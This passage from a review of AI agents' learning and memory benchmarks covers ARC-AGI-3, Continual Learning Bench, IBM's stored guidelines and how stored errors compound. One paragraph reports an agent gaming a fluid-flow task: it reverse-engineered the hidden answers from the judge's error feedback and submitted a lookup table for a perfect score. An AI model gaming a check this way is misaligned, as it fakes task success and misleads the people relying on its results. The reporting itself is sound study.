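The 6.9-point difference is good evidence that accumulated experience helps, though some of the difference may come from saved work rather than lessons. The continuous agent kept its half-finished programs, while each restarted agent had to write its own from scratch. Giving a fresh agent the latest files without the history would have shown how much the files alone contributed. The comparison also misses some learning, because each restarted agent had two hours to learn from its own mistakes.

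In the gravitational-wave run, the agent improved by building on its earlier work and the judge's feedback, though only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by 0.1 points or more. It first produced a complete analysis that the judge could score. When it could not match the published waveforms directly, it split the problem into smaller ones, such as aligning the signals from the two detectors. The judge's scores for each part then showed that the biggest remaining weakness was the estimated speed and separation of the two black holes. The agent concentrated on that part and raised its score from 64.2 to 89.0 in about an hour, using 17 submissions. Over the whole run, the agent's overall score rose from 42.8 to 67.0. An agent restarted every two hours would have had to find that weakness again each time.

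An agent can also learn the wrong thing from feedback. On an early version of a task about fluid flow, the judge reported the size of the error in each case. Over more than 400 submissions, an agent used these errors to work out the hidden answers and put them in a table, which earned a perfect 1.000. The best submission that used physics scored 0.165. The table would have been useless for any other flow. Zhu and colleagues revised or removed the tasks where they found such tricks, but acknowledge that their safeguards do not rule out every one.

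### What a longer context adds

A larger context window can help an agent on a long task even when the agent can write notes and keep files. Zhu and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with windows of 200,000 and one million tokens on 42 tasks. Both versions had the same tools and could save files. The version with the larger window was 5.8 points ahead after two hours and 4.4 points ahead after twelve.

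Files and summaries therefore did not fully replace the original record. Chhikara and colleagues similarly found that a model answered more questions about conversations correctly when it used the full history than when it used extracted facts.

The result also makes the ranking of models less certain. Opus 4.8 mostly ran with the million-token window, while the harness for GPT-5.5 compacted its context at 256,000 tokens. Opus led GPT-5.5 by 2.9 points after 12 hours, which is less than Opus gained from the larger window on the 42 tasks.

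### Does learning speed double every three months?

Zhu and colleagues also report that newer models learn faster. They define learning speed as the points an agent gains in its first two hours. To keep prior knowledge from distorting the comparison, they selected 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, around 7 on average. By this measure GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, learned roughly eight times as fast as GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI released 221 days earlier.

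An eightfold increase is three doublings, or one about every 74 days. A line fitted to the two best models at each release date gives a slower rate of about one doubling every three months. METR's time horizons instead measure the length of task that a model can complete.

Models with similar first scores may not have similar knowledge. Suppose a newer model knows much more statistics than an older one, but both fail at first because they misread the required file format. Once the judge points out the format, the newer model's score rises sharply. The benchmark counts this as fast learning, although the model learned only the format. Choosing tasks with similar first scores makes this more likely, because it leaves out tasks on which a model's extra knowledge shows immediately.

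Measuring by the clock can also favor models that write faster, since they can run more experiments in two hours even if they learn no more from each one. Zhu and colleagues reply that more frequent submissions do not explain the trend, because later models also improved their best score with a larger share of their submissions. This partly answers the objection, but a fast model can also do more testing in the inner loop before it submits anything, and counts of submissions do not capture that.

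The models also ran in different software harnesses, with GPT models in OpenAI's Codex and all the others in Anthropic's Claude Code, so the fitted line compares combinations of model and harness. This matters less for the eightfold figure, because both models it compares ran in Codex.

Growth like this also cannot continue for long on a scale that stops at 100. If the older model had gained 4 points and the newer one 32, another eightfold increase would mean a gain of 256 points. Newer models almost certainly improve faster on these tasks, but the three-month figure is based on seven months of releases and a small selection of tasks. It is a weak basis for predicting how fast agents will learn in a few years.

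### Learning an unfamiliar game

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark that directly compares how quickly agents and people learn. EdgeBench does not make this comparison, and it lets an agent make as many attempts as time allows. Each ARC-AGI-3 game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The agent can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody tells it the rules or the goal. It has to experiment to work out what each action does and guess what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so facts learned from human text should help very little. The first level is easy, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

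The score for each level depends on the number of moves:

level score = min(1.15, *h* / *a*)²

where *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the number of moves the agent took. If people need 10 moves and the agent needs 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. The limit of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so an agent that equals the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%. A game can never score more than 100%, and the final result is the average over all games.

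To set the baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game for the first time. A game qualified if at least two of them completed all of it. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among those who finished it, or the higher of the middle two if the number of finishers was even. People who gave up do not affect the baseline, so a score of 100% means roughly matching a typical person who succeeded. Only moves count, so an agent may do an enormous amount of computation between them. The benchmark therefore measures how much an agent learns from each move, regardless of time or cost.

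### From under 1% to 100% in nine months

At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the 55 semi-private games, which the foundation keeps unpublished for testing commercial models. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score by July was 7.78%, from GPT-5.6 Sol. In September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves more of the model's earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that Astra used fewer moves than the median person tested on 96% of levels. Astra turned each game into a set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves.

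Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the results that the foundation released on 4 December:

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

On this measure, the best agents now learn new games at least as efficiently as typical successful human players. But some of their skill may come from earlier practice on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers could train on large numbers of similar tasks, and suggests that this happened, intentionally or not, with the two previous ARC benchmarks. During one earlier test, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's code for colours even though its instructions had not mentioned it. Keeping the games unpublished stops a model from memorising them but does not rule out practice on similar ones.

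### What the agent keeps between moves

The two columns in the table differ mainly in what the model retains during a game. With the standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compacts long histories. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the provider adapter, using the same weights.

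OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved once it could keep its reasoning and compact its context. It completed all six levels of one game where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

Both the model and the harness, the software around it, contributed to Astra's near-perfect result. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the harness, which does explain the gap between Astra's two scores. But GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.78% on the semi-private games and 13.33% on the public ones, and even tripling the higher figure gives only about 40%.

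Other harnesses tell the model how to investigate a game. Zeng and colleagues' harness has the model write the game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33% to 95.35%. The higher score is somewhat inflated, because the researchers reran games that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and counted the better score. The foundation does not accept results on the public games as evidence of general ability, because those games are easier and designers can tailor a harness to them. In the foundation's early tests, one harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

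Keeping notes in ordinary files can also help an agent a lot. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that try a few moves at a time and record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The agent can still use these files after its context window fills up and it has to start a new one. The system used an open model on a single graphics card, with no training on the test games, and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

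An agent could save such files for its next game, but most of their contents would be of little use there because the foundation deliberately made the games unlike one another. It considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined.

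## Whether agents carry lessons from one task or session to the next

A lesson from one task helps with a later one only if the later task depends on something the earlier one revealed, such as how a particular client writes its prices. A test of whether agents keep lessons therefore needs a series of related tasks and a way to distinguish what an agent learned during them from what its model could already do.

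### Measuring what experience adds

Most AI benchmarks start every task from scratch and average the scores, so a model can do very well on them without learning anything from one task to the next. Giving an agent the same tasks in sequence doesn't solve the problem. Asawa gives the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose problems are independent, so solving one helps little with the next. Even if the tasks are related, a rising score may only mean that the later ones were easier.

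Gain, the difference between an agent's score with its experience and its score when reset before each task, avoids this problem because both scores come from the same tasks. But an agent that already scores 0.95 out of 1 when reset can gain at most 0.05, however well it learns. Asawa and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (average score with experience − average score when reset) / (maximum score − average score when reset)

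If an agent averages 0.40 when reset and 0.55 with experience, and the maximum is 1.0, it has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, so its normalised gain is 25%. A stronger agent that goes from 0.80 to 0.85 also has a normalised gain of 25%, although its score rose by only a third as much. If misleading notes lowered the first agent's score from 0.40 to 0.34, its normalised gain would be −10%.

Asawa and colleagues also report the score itself and the cost, since gain alone does not show how well an agent works.

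### Six tasks with something to discover

Continual Learning Bench, which Asawa and colleagues released in June 2026, applies this measure to six tasks with 301 problems in all. Each task is a sequence of 12 to 120 problems that share some hidden structure. The structure is specific to the task, so a model can't have learned it in training. Two or three specialists reviewed each task to check that it was realistic and that experience should help.

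In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon products and reviews. The column names are cryptic abbreviations, and the database stores prices in cents for electronics but in dollars for office products and musical instruments. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores

1 − (exploratory queries used / 15)

and a wrong answer scores zero. An agent that remembers the layout can go almost straight to the answer, while one that has been reset has to explore the database again.

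After question 20, the database changes. For example, electronics gets a new column of updated prices, but the old column remains. A query that uses the old column still runs and returns an out-of-date price without any error message. Asawa and colleagues tell the agent that a migration has taken place, and it also learns when its answers are wrong, but it has to work out which of its earlier lessons still hold.

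The other tasks have a similar design. An agent monitoring radio signals has to remember transmitters that have gone silent. An agent fixing bugs in two open-source projects can save time by remembering where the relevant code and tests are. In poker, the agent faces opponents with fixed habits, such as calling every bet, and some of them return later in the sequence.

### What the first agents learned

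Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and memory method, nearly all of them five times. The best was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full record of earlier problems in its context and no special memory system. Its normalised gain, averaged over the six tasks, was 25.4%. Applying the formula to the scores published for each task shows where that average came from:

| Task | Problems | What an agent can learn | Normalised gain |
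|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates and the effect of price | 71% |
| Answering database questions | 40 | Table layout and data formats | 25% |
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 | Which channels are in use | 24% |
| Fixing software bugs | 19 | Where code and tests are | 23% |
| Estimating patients' survival | 20 | Which traits predict survival | 7% |
| Playing poker | 120 | Opponents' habits | 3% |

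Sales forecasting accounts for nearly half of the average, and the other five tasks average about 16%. It is also the task where keeping old data helps most directly. Each year the agent receives one store's sales for the past year and must forecast demand at all three stores. The company's system discards older records, so an agent with experience has several years of data from several stores, while a reset agent has one year from one store. Keeping those records is useful, but it is more like storing data than learning a skill.

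The survival task is harder partly because the agent never learns how accurate its estimates were. It has to combine studies of a fictional disease, and the studies measure different traits and use different names for them. In one run, an agent with a notepad reached the fifteenth study, which lacked some of the traits it needed. The agent decided that the patient groups defined by those traits belonged to "a different study schema", and gave the same three survival figures for 28 of the 36 groups. Earlier studies contained evidence about those traits, but the agent didn't use it.

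Experience made some agents worse. In poker, Sonnet 4.6 won about 1.0 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand with a notepad, compared with 2.6 when it started every hand afresh.

The 25.4% average makes the agents look somewhat worse than they were, because even a perfect learner could not reach the maximum on some tasks. A perfect score on the database task requires answering even the first question without any exploratory queries, and a perfect score on the bug-fixing task requires fixing each bug in a single step. It is hard to say how far below 100% a perfect learner would average.

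### Plain context against memory systems

Asawa and colleagues used GPT-5.4 with five ways of keeping experience, and Sonnet 4.6 with three of them. The average normalised gains were:

| Method | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Full record in context | 20.1% | 25.4% |
| Mem0 (selected facts) | 20.2% | not tested |
| Coding harness (Codex or Claude Code) | 14.6% | 23.9% |
| ACE (playbook) | 8.6% | not tested |
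| Notepad written by the model | 7.8% | 18.2% |

Plain context beat most of the dedicated memory systems and cost less than half as much as ACE. But the ranking at the top is uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals for Sonnet 4.6 with plain context (25.4 ± 3.6) and the same model in Claude Code (23.9 ± 5.7) overlap almost entirely. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 and plain context had nearly the same gain and cost.

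The best method also depends on the task. On the database questions, GPT-5.4 had a normalised gain of 36% with Mem0 and 24% with plain context. This makes sense because facts such as "electronics prices are in cents" are easy to extract and look up. On the sales task, Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with its notepad than with the full record.

Asawa and colleagues suggest that extra processing can fill the context with unrelated information, and that a model may not readily revise what it has already written down. The length of the tasks probably also matters. Asawa describes them as medium-length and says they may not have tested the limits of plain context.

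By late November 2026, the figures on Asawa and colleagues' public leaderboard differed slightly from those in the paper. The highest gain was 24.1%, which Sonnet 4.6 reached both with plain context and in Claude Code. The leaderboard still had the original 12 systems. Its newest model was Claude Opus 4.7, from April, so these results are several model generations old.

### Keeping old lessons and absorbing new ones

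Two agents with the same gain may have learned in different ways. One might adapt quickly to each new situation but carry little over from the last, while the other carries a lot over but adapts slowly. Asawa and colleagues separate these by dividing each task into stages, such as the database before and after its migration, and splitting the normalised gain into two parts:

normalised gain = stability + plasticity

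The stability part comes from the first problem of each stage, when the agent has only its earlier experience to go on. The plasticity part comes from all the later problems, after the agent has seen some of the new stage.

Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the highest stability but adapted less well to new information. Plain context and Claude Code had the most plasticity. Two systems, ACE and plain context with GPT-5.4, had almost no stability, which Asawa and colleagues interpret as a sign that they lost information when the stage changed.

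That interpretation may be too harsh, because by the published formula stability has to be small when the stages are long. If the migration divides the database task into two stages, only questions 1 and 21 count towards stability, and at question 1 the agent has no experience to use. Suppose it remembers so well that it gains 0.6 at question 21, and that the room for improvement is 0.8. Its stability is

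(2/40) × (0.3/0.8) ≈ 1.9%

where 0.3 is the average gain over the two questions. Anything it remembers at question 22 or later counts as plasticity. The split can still be used to compare agents on the same tasks, but a stability near zero is weak evidence that an agent forgot what it had learned.

### IBM's stored guidelines

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026), a paper from IBM, provides stronger evidence that written lessons can help with new tasks. Agents practised on AppWorld, the simulated applications that Zhang and colleagues used to test ACE. After each practice task, the model that ran the agent wrote one to three short lessons about what to do differently. It then merged lessons that meant the same thing into guidelines. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 290 lessons from 147 attempts and merged them into 191 guidelines.

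The agents then tried 168 new tasks with and without these guidelines in the context. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% without them and 89.3% with them, a gain of 9.5 points or 16 tasks. That is 47% of the available improvement. Other models, each using guidelines it had written itself, responded differently:

| Model | Guidelines | Completed without them | Completed with all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
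| GPT-5.5 | 207 | 92.3% | 95.2% |
| GLM-5 | 72 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 191 | 79.8% | 89.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87 | 63.4% | 64.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 199 | 39.9% | 51.2% |

Most of these are single runs, and chance has a noticeable effect. When Jayaram and colleagues repeated identical DeepSeek runs, about 32 of the 168 tasks changed between success and failure, although the total hardly changed. They treat differences of less than about five tasks as noise. GPT-5.5's improvement is right at that limit, and Gemma's is well below it.

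The best number of guidelines also varied between models. DeepSeek gained only 2.9 points from a summary of 12 rules, and did better as Jayaram and colleagues gave it more guidelines. Of its 191 guidelines, 144 each came from a single lesson, and summaries tend to leave out such details. But gpt-oss-120b, the weakest model, did better with about 29 guidelines chosen for each task (55.4%) than with all 199. Zhang and colleagues' case for long playbooks therefore seems to hold for models that can find the relevant entry, but less well for weaker ones.

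Guidelines mostly helped with tasks that a model could nearly do already. DeepSeek's score rose from 81.2% to 97.9% on tasks of medium difficulty, and from 66.7% to 77.8% on hard ones.

The study also shows why each system needs its own baseline. DeepSeek reached 89.3% with IBM's guidelines and 80.4% with ACE, but most of that gap was not due to memory. The two agents used different instructions, and without memory they completed 79.8% and 72.0%. IBM's method therefore added 9.5 points and ACE added 8.4.

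ACE did much better on AppWorld than on Continual Learning Bench, perhaps because the lessons were of a different type. AppWorld agents tend to repeat the same procedural errors, such as reading only the first page of a long list, and a written rule can prevent these. The benchmark also reported whether each practice attempt had succeeded.

### The guidelines in IBM's products

IBM has built this memory system into two products, but DeepSeek gained its 9.5 points in a standard research agent, not in either product. The first trial in CUGA, IBM's assistant for business tasks, covered 50 tasks and found no significant effect. Jayaram and colleagues later discovered that a software fault had stopped the agent from saving any new memories.

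After Jayaram and colleagues fixed the fault, CUGA with GPT-4.1 completed 72.4% of the AppWorld tasks instead of 71.0%, or about two more tasks. With the newer GLM-5.3-Flash, adding 164 guidelines raised the score from 87.8% to 93.2%, or about nine more tasks. They ran each version twice, and both runs with memory beat both runs without it. With memory, the agent processed 36% more text per task. In the research agent, GLM-5 had started from almost the same score and gained nothing, so a model's starting score is a poor guide to how much memory will help it.

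Evidence from actual use is limited to one example from watsonx Orchestrate, IBM's platform for business assistants. An agent tried to submit an expense claim before converting the receipt photo to an accepted format, and had to submit it again. It saved a guideline about this, and when another employee's claim came with a different unsupported image format, it converted the receipt first and submitted the claim once. A bookkeeping agent needs to carry over lessons like this, but a single case can't show how often agents do so.

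### Tests of newer models

Anthropic has tested the memory of newer models but published much less detail. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said it had given the model persistent memory files while it played Slay the Spire, a card game in which players build a deck. The files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also reached the final act three times as often.

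Anthropic rightly compared each model with and without memory, but gave neither the scores nor the number of games. Fable 5's gain from memory was three times Opus 4.8's, which could mean 6 points against 2 or 45 against 15. The announcement is reasonable evidence that Fable 5 uses its notes better than Opus 4.8 does, but it gives little indication of how much Fable 5 learns.

In *Claude for long-horizon tasks*, Anthropic engineer Lance Martin (2026) described running the database task from Continual Learning Bench on several Claude models, which could save notes between questions. Performance improved from one model to the next, though Martin gave no scores. The models differed mainly in what they chose to save. The more capable ones saved general rules that would help in later sessions, while weaker ones recorded a specific fact.

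AI Architecture Hub, in *How to Build Self‑Correcting Loops with Claude Code’s Fable 5*, gives a second-hand account of what seem to be the same experiments. It describes a good note-taker as one that records a failure, investigates the cause, checks the explanation, turns it into a general rule and reuses the rule. Sonnet 4.6 mostly stopped after recording failures and guesses. Opus 4.7 left itself reminders such as "price might be in cents? verify", but its verification rate was only 7% to 33%. Fable 5's reached 73%, and it then wrote and reused general rules. These percentages measure how thoroughly the models checked their notes, not how many questions they got right.

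The account fits the original benchmark results. On the database task, Sonnet 4.6 had a normalised gain of 11% with its own notepad, compared with 25% when the full record stayed in its context. If newer models take much better notes, the advantage of keeping the full record in context may have shrunk or disappeared. To show that, someone would have to run Fable 5 or a later model both with its notes and with a reset before each question, and publish the scores.

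### Other benchmarks

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) does include newer models. It has 120 series of five assignments each, drawn from 89 professional roles. The agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next, and later ones draw on earlier work. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best, passing 47.7% of the 600 assignments and completing all five in 23.3% of the series. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2% of the assignments.

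These scores combine ability with learning. An agent that fails the second assignment gets no credit for the remaining three, even if it learned a lot from the first. When agents could resubmit a failed assignment after receiving feedback, the median improvement was 5.3 percentage points, but much of that could come from correcting the same piece of work. To find out whether the agents had kept a lesson, the researchers would need to compare them with agents whose memory they had erased between assignments.

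Some other benchmarks control the agent's earlier experience more closely. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), which tests whether agents improve over a series of machine-learning research tasks, describes AgentCL, a benchmark by Shu and colleagues. AgentCL arranges coding, research and reasoning tasks in controlled sequences to test memory and whether agents can combine lessons from different tasks. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) gives agents two basic tasks before a related but harder one, and compares them with agents that attempt the harder task without practice. This tests whether agents can apply a lesson to a problem they haven't seen, which is more demanding than remembering a fact such as where a database stores its prices.

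### Harvey's sixfold improvement

Anthropic reported the most dramatic figure, a roughly sixfold rise in completion rates for Harvey's legal agents after they began using dreaming, but this is also the weakest evidence. Continual Learning Bench and the IBM study compare the same agent with and without its experience and publish the scores. Anthropic made a similar comparison for Slay the Spire but published only a ratio. For Harvey, there is no information on what the tasks were, how many there were, or whether anything else about the agents changed at the same time.

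The same sixfold increase in completion rate can also describe very different results. A rise from 5% to 30% would be a normalised gain of 26%, about the same as that of the best system on Continual Learning Bench. A rise from 16% to 96% would be a normalised gain of 95%, which would mean the agents had learned almost everything they needed.

### Comparison with people

Continual Learning Bench has no published human score, though Snorkel AI, one of the organisations behind it, is working on baselines for some of the tasks. The specialists who reviewed the tasks judged that people could learn from them, but did not set a score to beat. The maximum score for poker comes from a simulated expert that already knows every opponent's strategy. ARC-AGI-3 has a human baseline, but it covers learning only within a single game.

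It is therefore unclear whether an ordinary employee would achieve a normalised gain above 25%. Gain is harder to measure in people than in agents, because researchers can't reset a person's memory between questions. For the database task, they could have one group answer all 40 questions in order and compare its results with those of newcomers who each answer one question without having seen the database. They would need several newcomers per question, because people's skill with databases varies so much.

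## When stored experience makes agents repeat mistakes

A stored record of past work does not always stop an agent from repeating an error. In Continual Learning Bench, for example, a poker-playing agent won less with a notepad than without one. An agent that keeps making the same mistake may have one of four problems, and the bookkeeping agent could have any of them:

1. It never stored the lesson. The session ends before the harness saves a note about cents, and the next morning the agent enters $125,000 again.
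2. It stored the lesson but did not use it. The note is in the files, but the harness does not retrieve it or the model ignores it.
3. The lesson was wrong from the start. The ledger accepts the $125,000 entry without complaint, so the agent saves the rule "enter this client's prices exactly as printed".
4. The lesson was right once but is now out of date. The client switches to dollars, and the agent follows its old note and records $1,250 as $12.50.

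In IBM's first CUGA trial, the agent never stored its lessons. Agents' failure to use stored lessons is also well documented. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which agents ignored or misread condensed lessons. More reliable storage and retrieval would fix both problems, but would make wrong and outdated lessons more harmful, because agents would follow those more reliably too.

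### Agents copy the examples they retrieve

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured how closely agents follow their own records. They studied three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one predicted a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. For each new task, the agent saw between one and four similar past tasks with the answers stored for them. The more alike the tasks were, the more the new answer resembled the old one. This helps if the old answer was right, so the results depended heavily on what the agent stored:

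| What the agent added to its memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that an answer key approved | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

On the driving task, Xiong and colleagues also replaced the agent's stored answers with correct ones, without changing which examples it retrieved, and performance improved immediately. When the agent stored everything, or everything a language model approved, the gap between the corrected and uncorrected versions grew as it worked. Wrong answers in memory therefore caused part of the loss, and the extra text alone cannot explain it.

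GPT-4o-mini is a weak model by current standards, but Zhu, Qi and colleagues found a similar effect in MiniMax-M2.1, a newer one. They picked customer-service tasks for which the agent retrieved a lesson that human reviewers had confirmed was wrong. When the agent attempted these tasks again, with 60 runs per condition, it repeated the error in 50% of runs with the bad lesson, 30% with the lesson removed and 20% with it corrected. This is good evidence that a bad lesson can cause a repeated mistake, but it does not show how often agents retrieve bad lessons, because the researchers chose tasks where this happened.

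### How an agent confirms its own errors

Outside a benchmark, an agent rarely has an answer key, so it often has to judge its own work. If the bookkeeping agent wrongly enters $125,000 and sees no error message, it may store the entry as a success. A month later it may retrieve that entry as an example, repeat the mistake, see no error message again and store a second wrong entry that seems to confirm the first.

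A small calculation shows how this can build up. Suppose the agent handles unusual invoices in batches of 100, and gets 20 wrong when all the examples it retrieves are right. It approves half of its wrong entries and 90% of its right ones. After one batch it has stored 10 wrong entries and 72 right ones as successes, so about 12% of its trusted examples are wrong. In general this share is

*p* = *e*ℓ / (*e*ℓ + (1 − *e*)*s*)

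where *e* is the error rate, ℓ the chance of approving a wrong answer and *s* the chance of approving a right one.

Now suppose that wrong examples mislead the agent, so that its error rate becomes *e* = 0.20 + 0.5*p*. It gets 26 wrong in the next batch, and the share of wrong examples rises to 16%. If the agent always retrieves from the latest batch, the process levels off with about 19% of trusted examples wrong and 29 errors per hundred invoices. Accuracy has then fallen by nine points, from 80% to 71%, but the share of entries the agent approves has fallen by only four, from 82% to 78%. The approval rate therefore reflects less than half of the decline in accuracy.

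Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) developed this model in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* and tested it on an agent that answered 1,534 database questions. The agent approved 76% of its wrong answers. The model predicted that 45% of the agent's trusted memories would be wrong, and 42% were. Without the feedback from memory to new errors, it would have predicted only 28%. The match is less impressive than it looks because the researchers estimated the model's parameters from the same runs.

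Even so, the agent answered 54.0% of the questions correctly with this memory and 52.4% without it, so a memory can evidently contain many errors and still help on balance.

How often a model approves its own wrong answers varies with the model and the task. On factual questions, the rate was 31% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 41% for GPT-5.4 and 54% for GPT-5.4-mini.

### Errors that survive the deletion of a rule

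Deleting a bad rule may not remove the error. Suppose the bookkeeping agent follows the rule "enter prices exactly as printed" for a week before someone deletes it. The week's records still show the agent entering prices that way, and a model that reads them for lessons may write the rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction.

They compared several kinds of memory on simulated household tasks, online shopping and school science, using three open models: Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, and the researchers then tested it on new tasks with its memory frozen. Average success across the nine combinations of model and benchmark was:

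| What the agent kept | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Rules and summaries only | 49.0% |
| Raw records plus rules and summaries | 49.3% |
| Raw records only | 53.5% |
| Raw records, with temporary guidance written for each task | 59.9% |

The paper's title overstates the problem, since every kind of memory in this table beat having none. But adding stored rules to the raw records lowered the average by about four points. For each task, the most successful design, which Wang and colleagues call anti-persistence, either shows the agent raw records or writes guidance from them and discards it afterwards. Storing the guidance instead cut Llama's success rate on household tasks from 54.7% to 26.7%, but Qwen's only from 96.0% to 92.7%, so the harm may be much smaller for stronger models.

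These results favour temporary guidance, but they do not prove that stored errors lead to new ones. Wang and colleagues looked for this directly by flagging rules associated with lower success. In most of the six cases examined, rules written from runs that had used a flagged rule were themselves flagged more often. This is only an association, since difficult tasks could lead to both low success and bad rules. In a separate test, Qwen completed about seven of 30 tasks without saved skills, twelve with useful ones and six with deliberately wrong ones. A difference of one task is too small to show that the wrong skills did harm.

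### Rules drawn from chance

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from an accurate record. A tool that works 90% of the time and runs once a day will fail about three times a month. If the agent looks for a lesson in every failure, it will regularly find reasons to abandon a good tool.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this in 256 invented workplaces, each with two interchangeable tools. A log of at least 180 runs per tool showed that one succeeded 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%. In the main test, the previous run had used the better tool and failed because of a temporary fault. A model wrote a lesson from that run, using instructions from ReasoningBank, a published memory system. A new session of the same model then received the log, the previous result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

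Across 11 models, the agents chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with this lesson and 0.4% with an irrelevant note. The lesson contained no evidence about the tools that was not already in front of them. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after the failure. Opus wrote in one lesson that a single failure was "expected variance". Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects, and the other six models larger ones:

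| Model | Standard lesson | Irrelevant note | Writer allowed to recommend no change | Writer told to judge the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 4.3% | 6.6% | 33.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 0.0% | 3.1% | 16.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 0.0% | 15.2% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 2.0% |

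Some of these choices were defensible, because in half of the workplaces the log had no information on whether failures were independent, and an agent might reasonably suspect that the better tool was still broken. The effect in those workplaces was about 18 percentage points. It was about 4 points where the log listed each failure as a one-off event, and the choices there were clear mistakes.

The standard instructions may be partly to blame, because after a failure they tell the model to work out what went wrong and how to prevent it. Nakayashiki tried two changes. One told the writer to judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew at the time, which cut the overall rate to 7.5%. The other used the same instructions after successes and failures and let the writer recommend no change, which cut it to 3.1%. But Nakayashiki didn't test either change on a tool that had really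 broken, so the changes might also stop agents from learning things they should.

Lucky successes had almost no effect in this experiment. After the worse tool happened to work, agents chose it again only 0.4% of the time. But these agents could see the tool's poor record in the log, which agents often cannot do.

### Task order and the spread of a habit

A lucky success did spread in an experiment without such a log. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5-mini on web-browsing tasks, some of which asked for the distance between two places. When a map website failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated the distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the Earth's surface and ignores roads. A few of these estimates happened to be accepted as correct. The agent saved the method and used it on later tasks instead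 of the website's route planner. The earlier the formula entered its memory, the more often the agent retrieved it.

Chance events early in a run can therefore affect the rest of it. Ye and colleagues ran each experiment three times, with and without memory, and found that scores varied more with memory in 17 of 24 cases. On 180 tasks involving the software site GitLab, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with it.

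The order of the tasks mattered even more. WebArena, a widely used benchmark, has 812 tasks, and its standard order begins with easier ones. In that order, the agent completed 54.8% of the tasks without memory and 56.3% with ReasoningBank, a difference that could easily be chance. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the agent scored about 4.5 points lower with ReasoningBank than without memory. This may be because an agent that starts with easy tasks builds up sound lessons before it meets the hard ones. Users do not sort their requests by difficulty, so published gains in the standard order may overstate what memory would add in practice.

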